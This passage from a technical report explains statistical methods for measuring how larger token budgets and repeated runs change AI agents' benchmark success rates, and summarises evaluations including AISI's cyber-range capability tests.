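The table below shows six hypothetical tasks with five runs each at a cap of 10 million tokens. Each entry is the number of tokens, in millions, that the run had used when it first succeeded, and a dash marks a run that never succeeded.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Passes by 2 million | Passes by 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5 | 5 |
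| B | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | – | 1.7 | 3 | 4 |
| C | – | 1.5 | – | 1.1 | – | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4.2 | – | 6.8 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 1.9 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 2.3 | – | 1 | 4 |
| F | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | | | | | **11 of 30** | **19 of 30** |

The success rate of a single run is 11/30 (37%) at the old cap and 19/30 (63%) at the new one, so the budget effect is 27 percentage points.

To find the effect of a second try, the evaluator applies the standard pass@k estimator separately at each cap, using the passes counted by that cap. Task B has three passes in five runs by 2 million tokens, so its pass@2 there is 1 − C(2, 2)/C(5, 2) = 0.9. Averaging over the six tasks gives:

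| | One run | Two runs, at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 2 million | 37% | 50% |
| Cap of 10 million | 63% | 78% |

A second try at the old cap adds 13 points, half as much as a larger budget adds. Doing both adds 42 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate effects.

The evaluator can also use the same runs to estimate the result of re-running only the failures. This means taking every pair of different runs of a task, treating one as the first run, capped at 2 million, and the other as the re-run, capped at 10 million, and averaging over all the pairs. The score would have risen from 37% to 72%. Of those 35 points, 13 come from re-runs that passed within the old cap and 22 from re-runs that passed beyond it. The earlier bounds would have placed the budget effect between 22 and 35 points, and the full design puts it at 27.

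Repetition can have effects this large on real benchmarks. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview's pass@1 was 34.4% and its pass@5 was 52.9%.

The estimator needs actual counts of passes for each task. Jiang and colleagues tried replacing these counts with predictions from a statistical model, which uses a question's text to estimate the probability p that a language model will answer it correctly within a given budget. They then calculated pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a budget of 512 tokens, the average predicted pass@10 was 0.901, but the recorded answers gave 0.514. Questions with similar predictions can have very different success probabilities, and the formula is sensitive to probabilities near zero. After they adjusted the predictions and accounted for this remaining variation, the predicted average fell to 0.521.

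### Why using the same runs for both caps reduces noise

An evaluator could instead make one set of runs at 2 million tokens and a separate set at 10 million. The difference between the two success rates would then include chance variation from both sets. Much of that variation cancels out when both success rates come from the same runs.

For a single task, let F1 and F2 be the success probabilities at the two caps. With shared runs, each run contributes 1 to the budget effect if it succeeds between the two caps and 0 otherwise. The variance per run is

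(F2 − F1)(1 − (F2 − F1)).

With separate runs, it is

F1(1 − F1) + F2(1 − F2).

If F1 is 0.5 and F2 is 0.6, the variance is 0.09 with shared runs and 0.49 with separate ones. The evaluator would need more than five times as many runs at each cap to get an equally precise answer from separate sets.

The saving is 2F1(1 − F2), so it is largest for tasks that the agent often passes at the old cap and often fails at the new one. It is zero for a task that the agent never passes at the old cap. Even then, sharing runs removes the need for a separate set of runs at the old cap.

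*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing helps when comparing models. Its example uses models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If two models answer different questions, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they answer the same questions, 8 points is enough, and averaging over many answers per question lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points. A comparison between two budget caps can use the same runs as well as the same questions.

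One advantage of separate runs is that they can show a success rate falling as the budget grows, as Bulut found on some maths problems. A curve computed from shared runs can never fall.

### Runs that hit the cap and runs that stop by themselves

If every run has the same cap, runs that hit it need no special treatment in the curve. A run that has not succeeded by 10 million tokens counts as a failure at that cap and at every smaller one.

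An evaluator may want to combine old runs capped at 2 million tokens with new ones capped at 10 million, much as *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* pooled runs with two limits. But if an old run hit its cap, the evaluator doesn't know how it would have turned out with 10 million tokens. Statisticians call such an observation censored. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats an agent's time to success this way, recording either when the agent succeeded or, if the budget ran out first, the point at which it did.

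A run that the agent itself ended isn't censored, because it would have ended the same way under any larger cap.

Jiang and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-8B for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, and they illustrate the difference with three of its responses. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing 43 when it hit the cap of 4,096 tokens. A higher cap might have let the third response reach 97, but it would not have changed the second, which had already finished.

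The following hypothetical example has 100 runs at each cap, with the same mix of tasks. The two groups behave identically up to 2 million tokens.

| | Runs capped at 2 million | Runs capped at 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed by 2 million | 20 | 20 |
| End by themselves without success by 2 million | 50 | 50 |
| Still running at 2 million | 30 | 30 |
| Succeed between 2 and 10 million | unknown | 15 |
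| Still running at 10 million | unknown | 15 |

The true success rate at 10 million is 35%, as the second group shows. Counting all the unknown runs as failures gives 55/200, or 27.5%. The correct way to combine the groups is to multiply the share of runs still going at 2 million by the share of those that later succeed when allowed to continue:

F(10 million) = F(2 million) + (share still running) × (share of those that succeed later) = 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.35.

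When there are many different caps, the evaluator applies the same step at each token count where a run succeeds and adds up the results. Successes and voluntary stops both reduce the share still running. This is the cumulative incidence method. Jiang and colleagues use a version that treats correct and incorrect answers as competing ways for a response to end.

The more familiar Kaplan–Meier method gives the wrong estimate if the evaluator enters voluntary stops as censored, because it assumes that censored runs would have done as well as those that continued. Suppose the 20 early successes in each group all come before the voluntary stops. The method then applies the later success rate of 50% to all of the remaining 80%, and estimates the success rate at 10 million as 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60. The true rate is 0.35, because the 50 runs in each group that stopped voluntarily can no longer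 succeed.

Medical researchers know this mistake well. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains that a hip replacement patient who dies can't later need a repeat operation, so treating deaths as censored overestimates the risk of one. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the same warning about patients who stop taking a drug for a reason other than the one being studied.

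How much treating wrong answers as censored distorts the results depends on how runs usually end. In the maths experiment, which covered ten model set-ups, the weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while most of the stronger models more often ran out of tokens. The mistake would therefore tend to overstate the weaker models' performance more.

Some runs end because of a separate stopping rule rather than the agent's choice or the budget. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when another model judged that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. On TerminalBench, when agents weren't told whether their answers were correct, this rule ended 65.5% of the runs and the token budget ended the other 34.5%. The same rule would apply under a larger cap, so these stops count as final outcomes.

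The combined estimate is valid only if the choice of cap did not depend on how a run was going. If the evaluator gave 10 million tokens only to runs that looked promising, their later success rate would be higher than the other runs would have achieved with the same cap. When the 10-million group is large enough by itself, using only those runs is simpler and avoids the problem.

The data can't show what happens beyond the largest cap, but the evaluator can still state a range. In the example, 15% of runs were still going at 10 million, so with an unlimited budget the success rate would be between 35% and 50%. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) uses the same reasoning to compare two set-ups. It first assumes that all the cut-off failures in one set-up would have succeeded and all those in the other would have failed, then assumes the reverse.

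### What five runs show about a single task

Task D looks budget-limited. None of its five runs passed within 2 million tokens, but four had passed by 10 million. Still, five failures are weak evidence that the task is nearly impossible to pass within 2 million tokens.

The 95% upper bound on a task's success probability p is the value at which the probability of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

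upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Straight failures | Success probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ruling out a success probability above 5% takes 59 failures in a row. Even if the agent passes a task only 2% of the time, just 30% of 59-run tests would have no passes.

Five runs are enough to show that the larger budget helps on task D, but not that the agent has almost no chance without it. Four of the five runs succeeded between 2 and 10 million tokens, so the larger budget raises the success probability by at least 34 points, with 95% confidence. An evaluator who looks through 100 tasks for striking cases like this one should expect some of them to be luck, since a 95% bound can fail for about one task in twenty.

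Requiring more than one pass reduces the number of tasks labeled solvable because of a single lucky run. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it. With five runs, a task with a success probability of 0.1 meets this standard about 8% of the time, compared with 41% if one pass were enough. The rule also excludes 19% of tasks that the agent passes half the time.

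The usual confidence interval, the Wald interval, is unreliable with so few runs because it relies on the estimated standard error, which can be misleadingly zero. In simulations by D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2026), 95% Wald intervals from three runs contained the true success probability only 25% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, whose coverage stayed close to 95%. For task D, the Wilson interval is 0% to 43% at the old cap and 38% to 96% at the new one.

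Averages over tasks take far fewer runs to estimate than effects on individual tasks. With 100 tasks and five runs each, the standard error of the average budget effect on those tasks is at most 2.2 points, because errors on individual tasks largely cancel out. At $10 per run, the 500 runs cost $5,000. Running each task 59 times would cost $59,000 and still leave many tasks without a confident label.

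### Uncertainty intervals

The estimated effects vary for two reasons. The agent would give different results if it ran again, and a different set of tasks would include easier or harder ones. The evaluator can account for both by resampling, also known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw N tasks at random from the N tasks in the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. For each task drawn, draw n of its runs at random, again allowing repeats.
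3. Recalculate the success rates at both caps and the difference between them.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each drawn run must keep its full record so that the results at both caps come from the same runs. *GraSP* (2026) similarly compares two methods for building agents on the same drawn runs and tasks. For a time horizon, the evaluator refits the curve in each resample. AISI used 1,000 resamples of tasks and runs for the horizons in its cyber evaluations.

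Resampling only the runs makes the interval far too narrow for a claim about tasks in general. D'Oro and colleagues simulated a benchmark of phone apps in which each type of task appears in several versions. Intervals based on resampling runs alone contained the true score only 17% of the time. Resampling both runs and versions raised this to 56%, and resampling the types of task as well raised it to the intended 95%.

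In the six-task example, the budget effect of 27 points has a standard error of about 6 points if the claim concerns only those six tasks. If the claim concerns tasks of that kind in general, the standard error is about 14 points, and more runs of the same six tasks would barely reduce it. Wang argues that people rarely care about the narrower claim unless the tasks matter in themselves, as important open problems do.

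The procedure has two small biases when there are few runs per task. Differences between tasks' observed pass rates already include some run-to-run noise, so drawing runs again in step 2 counts part of that noise twice. With five runs per task and an ICC of 0.5, this makes the interval for a success rate about 6% too wide. Step 2 also lowers pass@k, because drawing the same run twice doesn't give the task a second try. In the example, the resampled pass@2 at the old cap would average 47% instead of 50%. Skipping step 2 and keeping each task's runs together avoids both problems.

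*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) resamples only tasks, because attempts at the same task share its goal, tools and environment. The paper also reports two runs of an unchanged agent on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The two scores were identical, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points. A comparison with an interval that wide could not detect a budget effect of a few points.

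### A cheaper fallback with two arms

Five runs of 100 tasks at a cap of 10 million can use up to 5 billion tokens. If that is too many, an evaluator can re-run only the failures from the first run, once at the old cap and once at the new one. The old-cap re-run is the same-budget control described earlier. For the 49 failures in that example, the two re-runs together use at most 588 million tokens.

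In the example, 11 of the 49 tasks passed in the old-cap arm and 20 in the new-cap arm, a difference of 9 points on the 100-task benchmark. Unlike a count of passes beyond the old cap, this difference remains valid even if the larger budget changes how the agent works from the start.

Because both arms cover the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task:

| | Passes at new cap | Fails at new cap |
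|---|---|---|
| **Passes at old cap** | 7 | 4 |
| **Fails at old cap** | 13 | 25 |

Only the 17 tasks with different results in the two arms help to distinguish the arms. If the budget made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either arm. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would then occur about 5% of the time (McNemar's exact test, P = 0.049). The evidence for a budget effect is therefore borderline, even though the new-cap arm has nearly twice as many passes. Repeating both arms would make the estimate of the budget effect more precise.

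The fallback leaves out the tasks that passed the first time, some of which may also be more likely to pass with a larger budget. To include them, the evaluator can run a random sample of those tasks in both arms. Suppose the sample has 17 of the 51 passed tasks, and 13 pass at the old cap and 14 at the new one. Since the sample is a third of the passed tasks, the difference of one task corresponds to about three across all 51. This raises the estimated budget effect on the whole benchmark from 9 to 12 points, but an adjustment based on one task is very rough. The sample adds at most 204 million tokens.

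An evaluator can also add a control to an experiment that has already re-run its failures without one. For the 21 budget-stopped runs that Sonthalia and colleagues repeated, the control would use roughly 105 million tokens.

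## What evaluations with large budgets have found

Few published evaluations run every task several times with a large budget. The broadest is a June 2026 study in which McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tracked success against tokens used within each run. They didn't re-run only the failures, so selective re-running can't explain the gains they found. But their agents could submit many answers in one run, which also gave the agents extra tries.

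### The June 2026 study

The main experiment covered three Anthropic models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten runs per task on five benchmarks, five with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five without. The study also reused AISI's data from two cybersecurity tests, with five runs per task, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

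For the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared the success rate at their own cap with the rate at the budget typical of published evaluations. Where published budgets varied, they used the largest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
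| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The budget increases differ greatly. The cap is 78 times the typical budget for Humanity's Last Exam but only 1.4 times for TerminalBench. The software benchmarks also show a large gain when the starting budget is lower. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The small gains for these two benchmarks in the table therefore mean that their usual budgets are already generous. HealthBench is better evidence that some tasks don't benefit from larger budgets, because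 more than 600 times the typical budget added almost nothing.

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points equals 1.4 problems. The gain also varied widely between models (±11.0 points). Running each problem ten times reduces the chance variation between runs, but it can't show whether another dozen problems would give a similar gain. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

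### Longer work or more answers

Extra answers within a run raised scores by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath, measured from the first answer to the highest level reached.

On Humanity's Last Exam, extra answers probably account for most of the gain from the larger budget. The agents had no tools and could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens per response, so a first answer would usually fit well within 64,000 tokens. Most successes beyond that point must have come from later answers. Extra answers added 25.2 points when agents were told whether each one was right, compared with 9.3 points when they weren't.

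These later successes are not grading errors. The grader is a language model, and each extra answer is another chance for it to accept a wrong one. But when the researchers had two stronger models check a sample of answers, they found that the original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

On FrontierMath, some of the gain came from longer work. Successes after 1 million tokens added 11.7 points, while second and later answers added only 6.4 points over the whole run. So at least 5.3 points came from correct first answers that agents submitted after 1 million tokens. A cap of 1 million would have stopped those runs before they gave any answer.

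Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, where extra answers added 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without. It had no statistically significant effect on the success rate on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, however, agents with feedback needed five answers to get 90% of the gain, compared with 14 for agents without it.

### One long run compared with ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their recorded runs to compare one run at the full token cap with ten independent runs at a tenth of the cap each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs passed.

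| Benchmark | One run at the full cap | Ten runs at a tenth of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Comparing one long run with repeated short runs directly tests whether chance could explain the passes gained with a larger budget. On FrontierMath, a single run with 1 million tokens passed about 51% of the tasks (62.5 minus 11.7). Continuing to 10 million tokens raised this to 62.5%, and making ten separate runs of 1 million raised it to 65.3%. An evaluator who saw tasks fail at 1 million and pass at 10 million could have found about as many new passes by repeating the shorter run.

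By contrast, the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) all did better on FrontierMath with one long run than with ten short ones. This can happen only if, on at least one task, none of a model's ten runs passed within 1 million tokens but at least one passed later. Such tasks may be budget-limited, although ten failures are compatible with a success probability as high as 26%. With only 12 tasks, a single task also changes a model's ten-run score by 8 points.

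On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget across several runs. Splitting works only if each short run has enough tokens to reach an answer. Ten short runs began to outperform a single run with the same total budget at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models did better at large budgets, and the study splits this improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs for a task within its reach. Reliability is the share of runs that solve such a task.

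The table gives the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach | Output tokens needed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| AISI's cyber tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
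| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improve mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more consistently, while token savings are less regular. They compare models at the same large budgets, so their results don't show how much of the gain from a larger budget comes from newly solved tasks.

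Reach and reliability also overlap, because a newer model can meet the two-success requirement just by being more reliable than an older one. If the probability of success on a task rises from 10% to 40%, the chance of at least two successes in five runs rises from 8% to 66%. The task would then usually count as newly within reach, even though the older model could sometimes do it.

### Cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens

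AISI's first evidence for large budgets came from its work with Irregular, published in March 2026. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per run on a selection of its private cyber tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns on its own tasks. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets where older models gained little.

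Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each of these successes came from a run that a 10-million cap would have stopped, so the larger budget raised the success rate. But a luckier run might solve some of these tasks within 10 million tokens.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task within 10 million tokens and a 20% chance within 50 million. In ten runs, the number McFadyen and colleagues list for this work, the probability of no success by 10 million but at least one by 50 million is 0.9¹⁰ − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.24, so about a quarter of such tasks would appear to need more than 10 million tokens. With 50 runs per task, fewer than 1% would appear to.

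AISI similarly warns that its samples, though large enough to show that success rises with the budget, are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. It also can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, because the long runs relied on compaction.

### Multi-step attack ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluates seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and has 32 steps. The other range simulates an industrial control system and has seven.

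Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off at 100 million. The 59% is the largest gain observed, so it is probably partly due to luck, as the highest of several noisy results usually is. The steady rise with the budget is stronger evidence of the budget's effect than that single figure.

Newer models also got further with the same budget. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. The best single run in the study completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

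In later tests, which AISI reported in May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance (P = 0.37).

According to *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested completed this range with a budget below 30 million tokens. This is good evidence that completion usually takes more than that. But if all nine successes needed at least 30 million tokens, the true share of successful runs that finish with fewer could still be as high as 28% (95% upper bound).

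### Cyber time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

AISI estimates cyber time horizons at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that leading models' horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

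AISI later compared horizons at caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with the smaller cap to about 4 hours with the larger one. For the leading models, the fitted trend gave a horizon of roughly 2 hours with the smaller cap and 14 hours with the larger one.

These increases don't have the problem that may affect the Lyptus result, because AISI fits each horizon to success rates that count only passes within the stated cap. Failed tasks therefore don't get an extra try at the larger cap. The exact figures are still uncertain, since a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the set and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI also uses a penalised fit to keep the estimate finite when a model passes nearly every task, and in that case the strength of the penalty affects the estimate.

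The token cap also affects how fast AI appears to improve. For models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the smaller cap, they would double every two and a half months at the larger one.

A low cap probably has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. When a task took a person ten times as long, this minimum was roughly five to ten times as high. Chance may exaggerate this relationship. An easy task with 50 recorded successes is more likely to include one that used unusually few tokens than a hard task with two, so the hard task may seem to need more tokens than it does.

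### Whether success levels off

Evaluators sometimes report the success rate at the point where extra tokens stop helping. METR (2026) points out that this doesn't work if the success rate never levels off, so it matters how an evaluator decides that it has.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if the last doubling of its token budget raised its score by at least 0.3 points, equivalent to 1 point for a tenfold increase. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten on AISI's cyber tasks at 50 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens.

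The threshold for counting a curve as rising is low for samples of this size, so one or two lucky successes late in the budget can decide the result. Two successes in the second half of the budget are enough on TerminalBench, with 430 runs (five on each of 86 tasks), and one is enough on FrontierMath, with 60 runs.

When agents received feedback, 13.2% of TerminalBench runs, 5.0% of FrontierMath runs, 4.2% of Humanity's Last Exam runs and 0.3% of SWE-Bench Pro runs ended because they hit the token cap. Under the same rules, a larger cap couldn't raise success rates by more than these amounts, so it may help somewhat on TerminalBench but would make almost no difference on SWE-Bench Pro. Most other failed runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and a different scaffold might make better use of the remaining tokens.

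In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr and colleagues at METR say they think benchmarks often understate what agents can do. They expected scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off as they spent more on each task, but the scores kept rising. A footnote explains that the extra spending went on more attempts, with the best one counted, and that a single attempt typically does level off over time. The agent can see its own score on these tasks, so a real user could get the same gain from a scaffold that makes many short attempts within one long run and keeps the best.

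The same post describes PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve a language model. Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. A longer time limit wouldn't help these agents unless something also made them keep working.

Agents seem to gain most from large budgets when they can check their own progress. AISI finds the strongest gains in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can run a program or test a result. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests that early reasoning models improved only up to about the amount of computing they had used per task in training, while some newer ones continue to improve well beyond it. Tillman thinks this continued improvement may occur only in some domains, and expects it to be easier to achieve where a model can recognise small steps forward.

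A larger budget can stop helping even in cybersecurity. Kassianik and colleagues ran DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench with caps of $2.10 and $4.20 per run. The higher cap raised the success rate by only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +6.9, which is compatible with no effect or with a gain of several points. On a separate test of defensive security work, the runs that spent most didn't necessarily score highest.

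### Models released since June 2026

*AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well agents can write training data for other models. The researchers ran Kimi K3, released in July 2026, on 24 tasks with a 45-minute limit and then on the same tasks with a 180-minute limit. Its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. Both averages include every task, with two runs per task, so the gain doesn't come from selecting failures to rerun. If the 48 runs in each set are independent, the increase is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two sets also differed in other ways, so the extra time may not account for the whole gain.

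More time changed which tasks Kimi K3 did best on. It did best on the AutomationBench tasks with 45 minutes (0.31, compared with 0.18 on Terminal-Bench-Science), but best on Terminal-Bench-Science with 180 minutes (0.62, compared with 0.56 on the AutomationBench tasks). Time limits can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that the time limit caused most of the gap between two scaffolds, because one worked more slowly.

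Results on The Last Ones, a cyber range, still vary considerably by chance even with 100 million tokens per run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten runs. Its true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 40%. If UK AISI and CAISI repeated the nine failed runs with 200 million tokens and one passed, that would be no evidence that the extra tokens helped, because a 10% success rate would produce about one pass in nine runs anyway.

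GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, stalled on the same range. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then made little further progress on average, though it could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI can't tell from this whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

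The strongest recent models are now tested on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has better security and no planted route for an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and solved the range in all of them. A model with a success probability below 78% would solve all 12 less than 5% of the time. Chance therefore can't explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, but measuring the effect of the budget would require comparing success rates at different caps.

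## Choosing between longer runs and more runs, and reporting the result

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can make one long run or five runs of 2 million. The better choice depends on the agent's success rate at each token limit.

### One long run or five short ones

The long run succeeds with probability F(10 million). If the five short runs are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − F(2 million))^5. Short runs therefore do better when

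F(2 million) > 1 − (1 − F(10 million))^(1/5).

If the long run succeeds 60% of the time, five short runs do better when each succeeds more than 16.7% of the time (1 − 0.4^0.2).

| Success rate of one long run | Short runs do better if each succeeds more than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 9.7% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 27.5% |
| 95% | 45.1% |

Short runs also use a smaller share of their budget on rereading. In the earlier example of an agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step, a 10-million-token run ends during step 63, while five 2-million-token runs total about 140 steps.

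For a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to compare the options on each task and then average, as with pass@k. In the earlier example of six tasks with five runs each, five short runs solved four of the six tasks (67%), because the agent never passed tasks D and F within 2 million tokens. One long run solved 63% on average, which is close to the short runs' result, but the two options suit different tasks. On task D, four of the five long runs passed and none of the short runs did. On task C, the agent passed two of its five runs at either cap, so only extra tries helped.

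Runs often end before their cap, so the evaluator should also compare expected token use. If each short run succeeds with probability s and the evaluator stops at the first success, the expected number of runs is (1 − (1 − s)^5)/s. At s = 0.167 this is 3.6 runs, or at most 7.2 million tokens. In the six-task example, if every failed run uses its full budget, a long run uses 5.2 million tokens on average and a series of short runs uses 5.3 million. If the evaluator can't check for success after each run and must make all five, the short runs use 8.2 million.

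If an agent often gives up early, retries are cheaper still, and 10 million tokens may pay for many more than five of them.

### Abandoning a run partway

An evaluator could also watch a run and restart it if it seems to be going badly. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents across four combinations of model and scaffold. They simulated stopping some runs at 20,000 tokens and replacing each with another recorded run of the same task, with a combined cap of 75,000 tokens for the two runs. These counts include each message only once. For the agent that adds 5,000 tokens per step, 75,000 tokens counted this way would be about 600,000 under Inspect's default rule.

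In all 56 comparisons at that cap, letting the first run continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens than restarting. With SWE-agent and the model Qwen3.5, for example, continuing solved 28.7% of the tasks. Restarting the half of the runs that a statistical model rated least promising solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens on average.

Almost no run had finished by 20,000 tokens, so F(20,000) was close to zero and the abandoned runs had no real chance to succeed. Their replacements had only 55,000 tokens left. The early part of a run also couldn't be used to usefully predict failure. When the researchers compared successful and failed runs of the same task, their predictors ranked the successful run higher only about half the time, as expected by chance. This is a reason not to cut runs off before they can finish, but it isn't evidence against using short runs that often succeed.

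Bulut compared continuing with restarting on maths problems, using the same total number of tokens for each. Continuing did better in all nine exact comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points. However, the comparisons used cases where continuing from a late point in the model's reasoning had already proved reliable, which favours continuing. Given enough tokens, fresh attempts usually reached a high success rate too, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens.

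A restart can also keep some of the earlier work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), restarting from scratch after a warning of failure raised a coding agent's success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%. A method that Srinivasan and colleagues describe as carrying over the abandoned run's code edits raised it to 71.8%. A restart that keeps earlier work isn't an independent try, so an evaluator can't count it towards pass@k.

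### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes expected cost per success, a measure that covers both longer runs and more runs. It is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. For a single task, it estimates the average cost of retrying until a run succeeds. METR describes the same quantity as the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success.

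A model can have a low success rate and still have a modest cost per success. On one of Irregular's cybersecurity challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or about $965 per success. The successful runs on the second challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because a run stops when it succeeds, while many failed runs continue to the limit. If a limit of $15 per run had kept all the successes, the cost per success would have been $361 or less.

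The cost per success usually falls and then rises as the cap increases. With a very low cap, the evaluator pays for many runs that stop before they can succeed. With a very high one, most of the extra spending goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The 30 runs in the six-task example follow this pattern, again assuming that failed runs use their full budget:

| Cap (million tokens) | Successful runs | Total tokens (millions) | Tokens per success (millions) |
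|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
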